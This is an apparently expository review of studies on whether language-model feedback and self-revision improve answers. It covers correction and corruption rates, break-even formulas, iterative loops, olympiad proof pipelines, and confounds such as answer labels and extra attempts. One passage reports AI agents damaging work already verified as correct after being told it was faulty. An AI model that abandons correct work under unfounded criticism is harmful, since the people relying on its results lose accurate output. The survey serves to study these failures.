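# Does feedback from a language model improve or bias final answers?

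## How a feedback step works and how its effect is counted

Many systems built on large language models add a feedback step before the user sees an answer. A model writes an assessment of the initial answer, and the same model or another one then revises or confirms that answer. The step requires extra computation while the system is in use, but no retraining. In some experiments it raises accuracy by more than twenty percentage points, in others it lowers accuracy, and both results can occur in a single study. Counting both the wrong answers that revision corrects and the right answers that it makes wrong explains much of this variation.

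### The loop

For example, a model might be asked how many packs of 12 pens a teacher must buy to have 100 pens. It divides 100 by 12, gets 8.33, rounds down and gives an initial answer of 8. The critic, the model that writes the feedback, reads the question and the answer and writes that eight packs hold only 96 pens. The reviser, the model that reads the feedback and gives the final answer, changes 8 to 9.

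The same loop can also make an answer worse. Suppose the initial answer was 9, which is correct, and the critic objects that 8.33 rounds to 8. A reviser that accepts the objection replaces the right answer with a wrong one, while one that rejects it keeps 9. Both objections look alike because each is a short, plausible piece of arithmetic.

In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divide the loop into the same stages of initial response, feedback and refinement. Some experiments skip the feedback stage and ask the model to look at its answer again. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used both forms in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. Their models went straight from the first answer to the second on logic problems and word games, but wrote an explicit critique in between on harder reasoning questions. A gain from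 the shorter form is evidence about the effect of reconsidering an answer, but only weak evidence about the effect of written feedback, because the model received none.

### Who gives the feedback, and what settles the answer

The critic can be the model that gave the initial answer. This is called intrinsic self-correction when no tool, label or other model helps. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model that went wrong because it lacked knowledge cannot gain that knowledge by criticising itself. A second model may know what the first does not, but it may also object to a correct answer. Tools add information that neither model wrote. For example, a code interpreter runs the program and returns the error message, and a search engine returns documents.

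Some experiments also use a ground-truth label, the known right answer, to guide the loop, for instance by stopping revision as soon as the answer is right. Kamoi and colleagues classify such designs as unrealistic because the label is unavailable when a system is in use. Even one bit of information from the label can help a lot. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) told models only whether their first answer to a four-option question was right or wrong. A model that ruled out its rejected answer and guessed at random among the other three would already correct a third of its errors on average.

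The loop also needs a rule for what counts as the final answer. Usually the revised answer replaces the initial one. Other systems ask the model whether to keep or change its answer, and the way the program applies that verdict can determine the result by itself. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied revision in 29 openly available models. One of them, OLMo-3-7B, had 533 right answers out of 1,319 both before and after revision. The model chose to keep its answer in 869 cases, and the program kept it by default in another 432. The unchanged score therefore reflects the rule and is almost no evidence of how well the model can revise.

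A final answer can also come from a majority vote, which takes the most frequent of several answers, or from a comparison step, in which a judge compares candidates and picks one. Neither needs feedback. In *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), the model Llama 3.2 wrote two answers to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and another model, Qwen 2.5, chose between them. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.0% without any feedback to a reviser. Kamoi and colleagues treat voting and ranking separately from self-correction because neither refines an answer. Published systems often combine these methods with self-correction. Multi-agent debate, in which several model instances read one another's answers and update their own, usually ends in a vote, so a gain could come from reading the other answers or from the vote.

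### Four outcomes and two rates

However the loop is built, a right initial answer either stays right or becomes wrong, and a wrong one either becomes right or stays wrong. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed self-correction using these four cases, which they reduced to two rates. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong initial answers that become right after revision. The corruption rate, γ (gamma), is the share of right initial answers that become wrong. Terms differ between papers. Yang and colleagues call c the "critique score" and 1 − γ the "confidence level", while Zhang uses the terms recovery and harm.

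Stav and colleagues report each outcome as a share of all questions, which is a natural choice but can make corruption look mild. On multiple-choice items from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the model DeepSeek V3.1 changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5% of all questions. Only 13.5% of its initial answers were right, so it lost 63% of its right answers. Its accuracy still rose from 13.5% to 20.0% because it had so many wrong answers to correct.

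Both rates also require asking the same questions before and after feedback and recording which answers changed, because totals don't show how many answers were corrected or corrupted. Reitich illustrates this with a result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 right answers out of 200 after criticising itself. Corruptions must have outnumbered corrections by eight. Since nine answers were wrong at the start, the model could have corrected none and corrupted eight, or corrected all nine and corrupted seventeen, so c could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. In a second version of the test, the label protected right answers from revision and the score rose to 195, so the model must have made four corrections and no corruptions.

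### The break-even condition

Write p0 for baseline accuracy, the share of initial answers that are right, and p1 for accuracy after the step. The right answers at the end come from two places. Some were right and survived, a share p0(1 − γ) of all questions, and some were wrong and became right, a share (1 − p0)c. Adding the two gives p1, and subtracting p0 leaves

p1 − p0 = (1 − p0)c − p0γ

This is bookkeeping and rests on no theory of how models reason. It holds exactly for any set of questions on which someone has recorded all four counts. The step raises accuracy when the first term is larger than the second, that is, when

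c > γ · p0/(1 − p0)

The factor p0/(1 − p0) is the number of right initial answers for each wrong one. It is 1.5 at a baseline of 0.60, 3 at 0.75 and 19 at 0.95, so better initial answers require more corrections to offset a given corruption rate.

Suppose a feedback loop corrects 40% of wrong answers (c = 0.40) and corrupts 5% of right ones (γ = 0.05), and it runs on 2,000 questions. If baseline accuracy is 0.60, there are 800 wrong answers and 1,200 right ones. The loop corrects 320 and corrupts 60, a net gain of 260 answers, or 13 percentage points. If baseline accuracy is 0.95, there are 100 wrong answers and 1,900 right ones. The same loop corrects 40 and corrupts 95, so accuracy falls by 2.75 points. At that baseline, even a loop that corrected every error would lower accuracy if it corrupted more than one in 19 right answers.

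The table below gives five measured cases that follow the same pattern. They cover GSM8K (school mathematics word problems), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a short passage) and another set of mathematics problems. The last row is from *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), which tests Self-Refine, a well-known loop in which one model performs every role, on 680 model-problem pairs.

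| Model and task | Source | p0 | c | γ | c needed to break even | p1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Zhang | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 4.0% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | Zhang | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 45.6% | 88.2% |
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | Yang and colleagues | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 20.3% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | Yang and colleagues | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 46.8% | 92.1% |
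| Four models with Self-Refine, mathematics | *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* | 42.2% | 17.3% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 50.3% |

Zhang's two models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, 35.0%, and the larger one changed far fewer of its right answers to wrong ones. The larger model still lost accuracy because it started with about eight right answers for every wrong one. The smaller model gained 25.5 points, but part of that gain may come from the second pass making up for a poor first one. Its first pass scored 17.4%, probably well below what the model could do, since Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% on the same benchmark for an older model of the same family and size.

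A positive correction rate does not by itself show that the feedback is good. A model that ignored both the feedback and its earlier answer and made a fresh attempt would also turn some wrong answers into right ones. On average, it would turn just as many right answers into wrong ones, so its accuracy would not change.

Both c and γ can also vary for the same model. Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B three different instructions for its second look and averaged the results over three benchmarks. When they just asked the question again, c was 29.3% and γ was 9.1%. Telling the model to look for errors raised c to 48.7% and γ to 32.2%, while stressing confidence in right answers lowered c to 14.6% and γ to 3.8%. The instructions that led the model to correct more wrong answers also led it to abandon more right ones. Reitich found that both rates also change when two models swap the roles of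 helper and answerer, and they change with the mix of questions too. The worked example above is therefore a simplification, because it holds both rates fixed while the baseline changes.

### Repeated rounds

Many systems run the loop several times, feeding each round's final answer into the next. If c and γ stay constant, accuracy after round t + 1 depends only on accuracy after round t:

p(t + 1) = c + (1 − c − γ) · p(t)

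Accuracy stops changing when corrections and corruptions cancel, which happens at c/(c + γ). With c = 0.40 and γ = 0.05, this limit is 0.889. Over the first three rounds, accuracy that starts at 0.60 rises to 0.73, 0.80 and 0.84, while accuracy that starts at 0.95 falls to 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90. Each round closes 45% of the remaining distance to the limit, since c + γ = 0.45. The limit is also the break-even point, so a round raises accuracy that is below it and lowers accuracy that is above it.

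Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this result for self-correction and tested it. Their formula is

Acc_t = Upp − α^t (Upp − Acc_0)

where Acc_0 is baseline accuracy, Acc_t is accuracy after t rounds, Upp is the limit c/(c + γ), and α is 1 − c − γ, the fraction of the gap that survives each round. They measured the two rates in a single round, used them to predict five, and found that the predicted curves stayed close to the real ones across their models and benchmarks. They also set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B by hand, at 0%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and every run converged on the same value. The name Upp is short for "upper bound", which is apt only for runs that start low; for the run that started at 100%, the limit was the level to which accuracy sank.

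The formula shows why a label is so powerful. If the label stops revision of every right answer, γ is zero and the limit is 100%, so accuracy approaches 100% over enough rounds at any correction rate above zero. Yang and colleagues also tested this case, and accuracy climbed towards 100%.

Two other groups arrive at the same limit. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) applies it to long chains of revision on hard problems, where even a weak reviser is enough because right answers end up in the majority as long as c exceeds γ. In *MarkovScale*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared predicted and actual limits for one 7-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks and found an average difference of 2.88%. When they tried to predict the rates for individual questions, the estimates were too unstable to use, so they used averages for each benchmark instead.

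That instability casts doubt on the assumption that the rates are constant. Each rate is an average over questions that differ, and revision changes the mix of questions from round to round. Suppose that half of 400 wrong answers have an 80% chance of repair in any round and the other half have none. The first round repairs 160, so c is 40%. Of the 240 errors left, 200 are beyond repair, so c drops to about 13% in the next round. *FormalRx* (2026) describes this effect in a system that translates mathematics into a formal language, where the first round of refinement resolved the problems that were easiest to fix.

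Programming gives the clearest measurements. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, had 18 models repeatedly try to repair their own faulty programs and found that most lost 60–80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* also found that the information gained from revision fell to almost nothing after the first of up to five passes. Differences in experimental design may partly explain the conflict with Yang and colleagues. In their experiments, the model saw only the latest answer in each round, so the rounds were much alike, whereas a debugging session accumulates a history of failed repairs. Their check that the rates hold steady also covered only self-correction, without outside feedback.

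Assuming constant rates is even worse when successive rounds use different models or instructions. Reitich ran two different steps in sequence and predicted the final accuracy from rates measured separately for each step. Predictions using rates pooled across problem types were off by 12 points on pairs of linear equations and 11 points on the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each problem type reduced those errors to about 2 and 6 points.

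Researchers interpret the evidence on these two rates in three ways. Some hold that feedback improves answers. Stav and colleagues found improvement on every benchmark they tried when they pooled their five models, with large and consistent gains on logic problems whose solutions are easy to check. Others, including Kamoi and colleagues, attribute many of the reported gains to ground-truth labels, weak initial answers and a lack of comparison with strong alternatives such as voting. Still others worry most about corruption. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes, in its review of recent work, an experiment across six kinds of task in which AI agents damaged work already verified as correct after being told it was faulty.

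## The view that feedback improves answers

Researchers who expect feedback to help usually point out that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A model that gives a wrong answer may still be able to recognize the error, but it won't use that ability unless prompted to check. If the check is reliable, the reviser will keep right answers, so the corruption rate will stay near zero and almost any correction rate will produce a net gain.

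### Why checking can be easier than producing

Logical formulas give the clearest example. A satisfiability problem, or SAT, consists of clauses that join true-or-false variables with "or", and the task is to find values that make every clause true. Suppose the clauses are (x1 or x2), (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3), and a model proposes that all three variables are true. The first clause holds because x1 is true, and the second because x3 is true. The third fails because x2 and x3 are both true. This check takes three short steps and also suggests a repair, since making x2 false satisfies the third clause without breaking the other two.

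The advantage grows with the size of the formula. One formula that Stav and colleagues gave their models has 19 variables and 40 clauses. It has 524,288 possible assignments, but checking one means reading at most 40 clauses.

Mathematical proofs are similar, because a reader can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones without being able to invent the proof. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, accept this argument only for verdicts of right or wrong. A critic that can't solve the problem can't tell whether a gap in the proof is a slip or a fatal flaw, so its scores are a poor measure of progress. Useful feedback usually has to go beyond a verdict, which makes it harder to write than the argument suggests.

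A second pass can also help when the first ran out of tokens (short pieces of text) for reasoning, even if the model can't check answers. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) worked with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is limited to 32,768 reasoning tokens per query. It almost always reached that limit on its first draft of an olympiad solution, and a second query let it continue.

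### Early gains, mostly outside mathematics

The best-known early case for this view is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). In this method, a single model writes a draft, gives feedback on it, and uses the feedback to revise it, with a separate prompt for each step. The model repeats the feedback and revision steps up to four times, stopping early if the feedback indicates that the draft needs no more work. Each revision prompt also includes all the earlier drafts and feedback, so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes.

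To get feedback that points to a particular fault and proposes a particular change, Madaan and colleagues put examples of such feedback in the prompt. In one case, the model had written a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. Its feedback was that the loop was slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n + 1)/2, which the revised program used.

"Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback" reports an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. With GPT-4, the share of slow programs that the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, and its score for writing a sentence that contains 20 to 30 required keywords rose from 15 to 45. Missing keywords are easy to spot, so we would expect a large gain on this second task if feedback helps because checking an answer is easier than producing one.

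The biggest reported gain was in dialogue, where GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6. For all three models, the scores before and after refinement add up to 100, as they would if a judge had chosen between the two responses. If so, the judge chose GPT-4's refined response about three times in four. That would be a clear preference, but the 49-point difference would be a winning margin, which can't be compared with a gain in accuracy. Madaan and colleagues also compared 150 pairs of responses themselves, without knowing which was which. They preferred the refined response in 48% of cases and the original in 20%.

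The method added at most 0.2 points on school mathematics problems. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to reasoning that looks consistent even when one line is wrong. Checking an answer is therefore not always easy, even when every question has a single right answer.

The same paper directly tests how much feedback contributes. ChatGPT sped up 24.8% of programs when it revised without feedback, 26.0% with generic advice to make the code more efficient, and 27.5% with specific feedback. Its first drafts scored 23.9%, so feedback would account for 2.7 of the 3.6 points gained. However, another table in the paper lists the first drafts at 22.2%, so differences of a point or two may be noise. Feedback had a much larger effect when the task was to rewrite a review with the opposite sentiment. Revisions scored 43.2 with specific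 feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero without feedback.

Madaan and colleagues also tested whether the gains come from extra attempts. They had ChatGPT write four separate outputs and asked people to compare them with one refined output. People preferred the refined output to all four.

When refinement failed, the feedback was usually at fault. Madaan and colleagues read 35 failed cases from programming and mathematics. The feedback proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% of them and misidentified where the error was in 33%. In the other 6%, the reviser mishandled good feedback. This fits Dang and colleagues' distinction between reaching a verdict on an answer and knowing what is wrong with it. The method also needs a capable model. Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, often failed to write feedback in the required format and tended to repeat its old answer even when the feedback was supplied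 to it.

### Which tasks benefit from a second pass

Three years later, Stav and colleagues tested newer models on tasks chosen to show where revision might work. They used Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini Pro. "Gemini Pro" refers to two models, because Gemini 3 Pro Preview became unavailable partway through and they switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The tests consisted of 234 SAT formulas, about 900 questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and three word games. SAT and the games used the two-step protocol, which has no separate critique, and BBEH and HLE used the three-step protocol.

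The table gives results before and after revision. The first four rows are percentages of right answers and the last three are game scores.

| Test | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, short answer | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
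| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7 | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Wordle | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.42 → 0.44 |
| Codenames | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

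Every model improved on SAT, where right answers became wrong on at most 2.1% of all formulas, compared with up to 13.25% of questions on BBEH and HLE. The contrast was clearest for Claude Haiku, which corrected 74% of its wrong assignments on SAT and changed none of its right ones to wrong. On multiple-choice BBEH, it corrected 20% of its wrong answers but changed 38% of its right ones to wrong, and its accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

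Claude Haiku also did worse after revision in Codenames, a game in which the model gives a one-word clue meant to lead a partner to three target words and away from three decoys. Haiku replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, so its second pass did little to separate good clues from bad ones. The other four models changed their clues less often and improved.

To test whether ease of checking explains such differences, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easily someone could verify an answer to each of the 23 BBEH tasks. Tasks rated easier to verify tended to have larger average gains from revision, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly). Tasks that needed more reasoning also tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.54. Baseline accuracy had almost no relation to the gain (0.05), so weak first answers don't explain the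 pattern.

The relationship between verifiability and improvement is still loose. Scores rose the most on logic-grid puzzles, by 16.2 points, although these had a verifiability rating of only 36 out of 100. A bracket-matching task had the highest rating, 83, but scores on it rose by 3.1 points. The correlation was statistically significant for three of the five individual models, and it was only 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro.

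Some of the improvement may come from differences between the prompts. On the short-answer BBEH questions, the first prompt asked for the exact word or number, while the revision prompt allowed the model to think step by step. On SAT, only the second prompt explained how to check each clause. Stav and colleagues made sure that the later prompts added no information about the problem, but a first prompt with equally helpful instructions might have raised scores too. This concern applies less to HLE, because its first prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning. All five models improved on HLE, although only DeepSeek's and Flash Lite's gains were statistically significant.

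The study never compares revision with fresh attempts or a majority vote, which is its main gap. This matters least for the SAT result, where Mistral Large corrected half of its wrong assignments and kept 94% of its right ones. Fresh attempts from the original prompt would on average have left its accuracy at 34.6%. The model probably identified many of its right answers as correct, although easy formulas would also tend to stay right on a second try. The critique's contribution is much less clear on BBEH and HLE, where models lost many more right answers.

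### Check-and-revise loops in mathematics

Writing mathematical proofs has become the most ambitious use of feedback. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes mathematical agents as increasingly organised around repeated rounds of proof, critique and revision. Huang and Yang built an influential early agent of this kind using only prompts and tested it on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

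In Huang and Yang's loop, the model drafts a solution and then tries to improve it. The same model, prompted as a critic, then checks the solution line by line and lists critical errors, which break the logic, and justification gaps, where the argument is incomplete. An optional step removes mistaken complaints from this list. The model then revises its solution, and the critic checks it again. The critic also acts as a judge, because the loop accepts a solution only if it passes five checks. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure several times for each problem.

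The loop solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The evaluation group MathArena had earlier asked each model to write 32 solutions and pick its best, and the models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. MathArena also ran Huang and Yang's code on the IMC, a university competition, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the loop and 57.7% without it.

Huang and Yang write that the gain over the best of 32 "isolates the contribution of our pipeline". That is reasonable for the pipeline as a whole, but the contribution of feedback remains unknown. They saw solutions improve noticeably in the second step, before the critic had written anything. The repeated runs and the five checks could also raise the score, and Huang and Yang did not test the loop without feedback. The pipeline and the best-of-32 baseline also used very different amounts of computation.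 Dang and colleagues describe up to 100 runs of the pipeline, each with about 20 rounds, which could mean thousands of model calls for a single problem.

The loop did much worse on a harder test of 30 olympiad-style problems. Expert graders gave it 24%, although its own critic had given full marks five times to solutions for 28 of the 30 problems. One solution that passed all five checks contained a statement that it was incomplete. Dang and colleagues call this failure a "cognitive well", in which revision settles on a wrong solution that both the reviser and the critic accept. They suspect that the loop causes this, since each revision removes the flaws the critic detects and leaves the rest. A critic that judges fresh answers well may therefore do worse on answers revised in response to its own feedback.

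Their remedy is to take doubtful claims out of a stalled proof and have fresh instances of the model, which haven't seen that proof, try to prove each claim and its opposite. The reviser then receives the results. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this method scored 55%. Without the separate testing of claims, the loop scored 34.3%, even though it could spend about 2.1 million tokens on each problem, as many as the full method used on its hardest one. The 21-point difference came from new work on parts of the problem, which gave the reviser information that rereading the proof had not. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the difference, and neither does ordinary feedback, which both versions had.

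Dang and colleagues also found that the loop did better with a stricter critic than with the critic whose marks agreed best with human marks. The stricter critic passed 17.2% of bad proofs, compared with 26.9% for the other. Passing a bad proof can end the work, whereas rejecting a good one only leads to another round, because their system keeps its best solution so far. In a loop that always takes the latest revision, a strict critic would put more right answers at risk.

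Other systems also guard against false acceptance. In the closed-book experiment of *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), the prompt for the second attempt at a conjecture calls the first attempt "untrusted research notes" and instructs the model to verify any claim before relying on it. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) proposes a loop in which any rejection must include evidence and the location of the error. Once a proof is accepted, the model translates it into Lean, a language whose software checks every step, and a person confirms that the formal statement matches the original.

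Loops of this kind now contribute to research. Aletheia, the system in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), combines a generator, a verifier and a reviser. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Aletheia solved six of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet made public. For *GenLimitLib* (2026), researchers used GPT-6 models in rounds of proof, testing and review to obtain new theorems about language generation, all verified in Lean. The theorems are good evidence that the process works, but we can't tell from them how much the reviews contributed, because the number of rounds varied by question.

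Systems can also reach this level without revising their answers in response to feedback. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) cites Nomos, which achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Nomos generated many solutions in parallel, scored them and consolidated the best.

Formal proof makes it easier to measure what feedback adds. *OProver* (2026) removed the rounds in which its model sees the proof checker's messages and tries again. The share of theorems proved fell from 21.7% to 15.8% on one set of problems and from 31.9% to 22.4% on another. However, this removed the extra attempts as well as the messages.

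An experiment in *VERITAS* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the feedback's text. This system prompts ordinary models to search for Lean proofs, and its search phase solved 37 theorems with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 53 with GPT-6 Luna. When the researchers hid rejected attempts and their error messages from the model that proposes proof steps, while Lean still accepted or rejected each step, the system solved four fewer theorems with Haiku and five fewer with Luna, about a tenth of the search phase's total. Repeated rounds of building on accepted steps mattered more, adding eight theorems with Haiku and thirteen with Luna to those found in the first round.

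## The view that the gains come from answer labels and extra attempts

Sceptics accept that scores often rise after a feedback step, but they doubt that the feedback causes the rise. Many early experiments used ground-truth labels to decide when to stop revising. In others, the feedback method generated more answers than its baseline, or the revision prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested all three explanations with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023).

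### Labels that tell the loop when to stop

Suppose a model answers 1,200 questions with five options each and gets 900 right, or 75%. A program then checks every answer against the label. It leaves the 900 right answers alone and replaces each of the 300 wrong ones with a random guess among the four untried options. About 75 guesses will be right, so accuracy rises to 81.25%. In the next round, 225 wrong answers remain with three untried options each, another 75 guesses succeed, and accuracy reaches 87.5%. Two more rounds bring it to 100%, although the program never uses the content of the questions.

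The label does this by keeping right answers from being changed. Without it, the same guesser would have to replace every answer. It would make all 900 right answers wrong and correct only 75 of the wrong ones, leaving accuracy at 6.25%. The correction rate is 25% either way, but the label cuts the corruption rate from 100% to zero.

Huang and colleagues used this kind of guessing to examine a gain of about 15 points that Kim and colleagues had reported on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. Kim and colleagues' method stopped revising once the answer was right. When Huang and colleagues repeated it for up to two rounds, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, while random guessing would have reached 87.9%. GPT-4 rose from 82.0% to 85.5%, below the 91.0% expected from guessing, probably because it could return to an answer that the label had already ruled out.

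This objection is weaker in mathematics, where there is no short list of options to exhaust. GPT-3.5 gained 8.4 points on GSM8K with labels, and guessing random numbers would not have produced that gain. A result with labels can also show the most that the loop could achieve with a perfect checker. Programmers sometimes have something close to a perfect checker because they can run tests on the code, but anyone who has the label for an ordinary mathematics problem already has the answer.

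Huang and colleagues then removed the labels and let the model revise every answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each condition. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, which the models had to recall from memory.

| Model and test | Initial answer | With labels, up to two rounds | Without labels, one round | Without labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
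| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

All six scores rose when the models had answer labels, and all six were below their starting point after two rounds without them. Some of the differences are tiny. On the 100-question HotpotQA set, for example, GPT-3.5 lost only one answer. GPT-4's result on GSM8K is the best known, and its percentages correspond to the 191, 183 and 195 right answers given earlier. These scores are good evidence that a label can make a harmful feedback loop look helpful, but little can be inferred from them about what current models can do, because both models date from 2023.

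### What the totals hide

Reitich's bounds for GPT-4's unaided round are 8 to 17 corruptions and zero to nine corrections. These put the corruption rate between 4.2% and 8.9% but leave the correction rate undetermined. When baseline accuracy is this high, totals can be used to estimate the corruption rate fairly well, but they provide almost no information about the correction rate.

The run with labels corrected four answers. If the unaided round also corrected four, it changed twelve correct answers to wrong ones. Twelve is only a guess, because Huang and colleagues sampled with some randomness and the run with labels allowed a second round.

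By the same arithmetic, when GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round, the model abandoned at least 49.7% of its right answers. If it also corrected all its wrong ones, it abandoned 82%. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in this test often seem relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems with its answer may push it towards one of them.

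GPT-3.5 changed its answers less often on GSM8K, where it kept its initial answer on 74.7% of problems over two rounds. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. In one problem, someone eats two yogurts a day, priced at four for $5, and the model had to work out the cost over 30 days. It correctly answered $75. When asked to find problems with its answer, it said its daily cost of $2.50 was wrong and changed the total to $37.50.

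Huang and colleagues reason that a good first prompt should already produce an answer close to the best the model can do, and that a generic request to look for problems adds no information about the question. The request can still change the answer, and some of those changes will be for the worse. This argument is persuasive for questions that are as hard to check as to answer. It is weaker for problems such as logical formulas, where the second pass can run a simple test that the first pass skipped.

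### More answers than the baseline

In multi-agent debate, the effect of extra attempts can be mistaken for the effect of feedback. Du and colleagues reported that several instances of ChatGPT gave better answers after reading one another's responses. One of their baselines was a majority vote over three answers. Debate among three instances also starts with three answers, but each round adds three more, so two rounds require nine in total.

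Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same prompts and an early version of GPT-3.5. They used all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, whereas Du and colleagues had used 100. They also compared debate with voting over the same number of answers.

| Answers generated per problem | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

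A single answer scored 76.7%, so debate and voting both helped. Debate was slightly ahead of a vote over three answers, but it trailed by 2.1 points when each method used six answers and by 5.2 points when each used nine. The second round of debate added nothing, while adding three more answers to the vote gained 2.9 points. Matching the methods by number of answers still favours debate, because a model that reads other answers before writing its own processes more tokens. The result covers one model and one benchmark, and a later section covers the debate experiments that followed.

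The voting figures also suggest that most of the 8.4-point gain from label-guided self-correction on GSM8K could have come from trying again, with little or no help from the feedback. Whenever a vote over three answers is right, at least one of the three is right, so using labels to pick from three fresh attempts would score at least the vote's 82.5%, and probably more. Label-guided self-correction, which also allowed three answers in all, scored 84.3%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different versions of GPT-3.5.

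In early work, Madaan and colleagues partly addressed this issue by comparing one refined output with four separate drafts, but they judged that comparison by human preferences, not by the number of correct answers.

### A second prompt that is better than the first

Feedback can also appear to help because the first prompt left out part of the task. Madaan and colleagues reported that refinement raised ChatGPT's coverage of required keywords from 44.0% to 67.0% in the keyword-writing test from *Self-Refine*. Huang and colleagues found that the first prompt never explicitly told the model to include every keyword, while the feedback identified the missing ones.

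With the original prompts and a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, Huang and colleagues measured keyword coverage of 53.0% before refinement and 61.1% after it. They then wrote a new first prompt that asked for all of the keywords. It reached 81.8% with one model call, while the refinement procedure used seven. Applying the original refinement prompts to these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%. The apparent success of feedback had depended on a first prompt that lacked this short instruction, so Huang and colleagues recommend putting equal effort into the first prompt and the refinement prompts.

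A second pass can also raise the score by getting the model to finish its answer. Scoring programs look for a final answer in a set format, such as a letter after a marker, and usually count the response as wrong if they can't find one. If the model runs out of tokens on its first response and then gives the right answer in its second, the program records a correction, even though the first response might have reached the same answer with more tokens.

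Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured this effect in four Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and in Gemma-4-12B. They split the change in accuracy into three parts:

change in accuracy = content change + format recovery − format loss

The content change is corrections minus corruptions, counted only on questions where the program could read both answers. Format recovery is the share of questions where an unreadable first answer became readable and right. Format loss is the share where a right first answer was followed by an unreadable one. All three are shares of all questions, so the content change plus format recovery minus format loss exactly equals the total change in accuracy.

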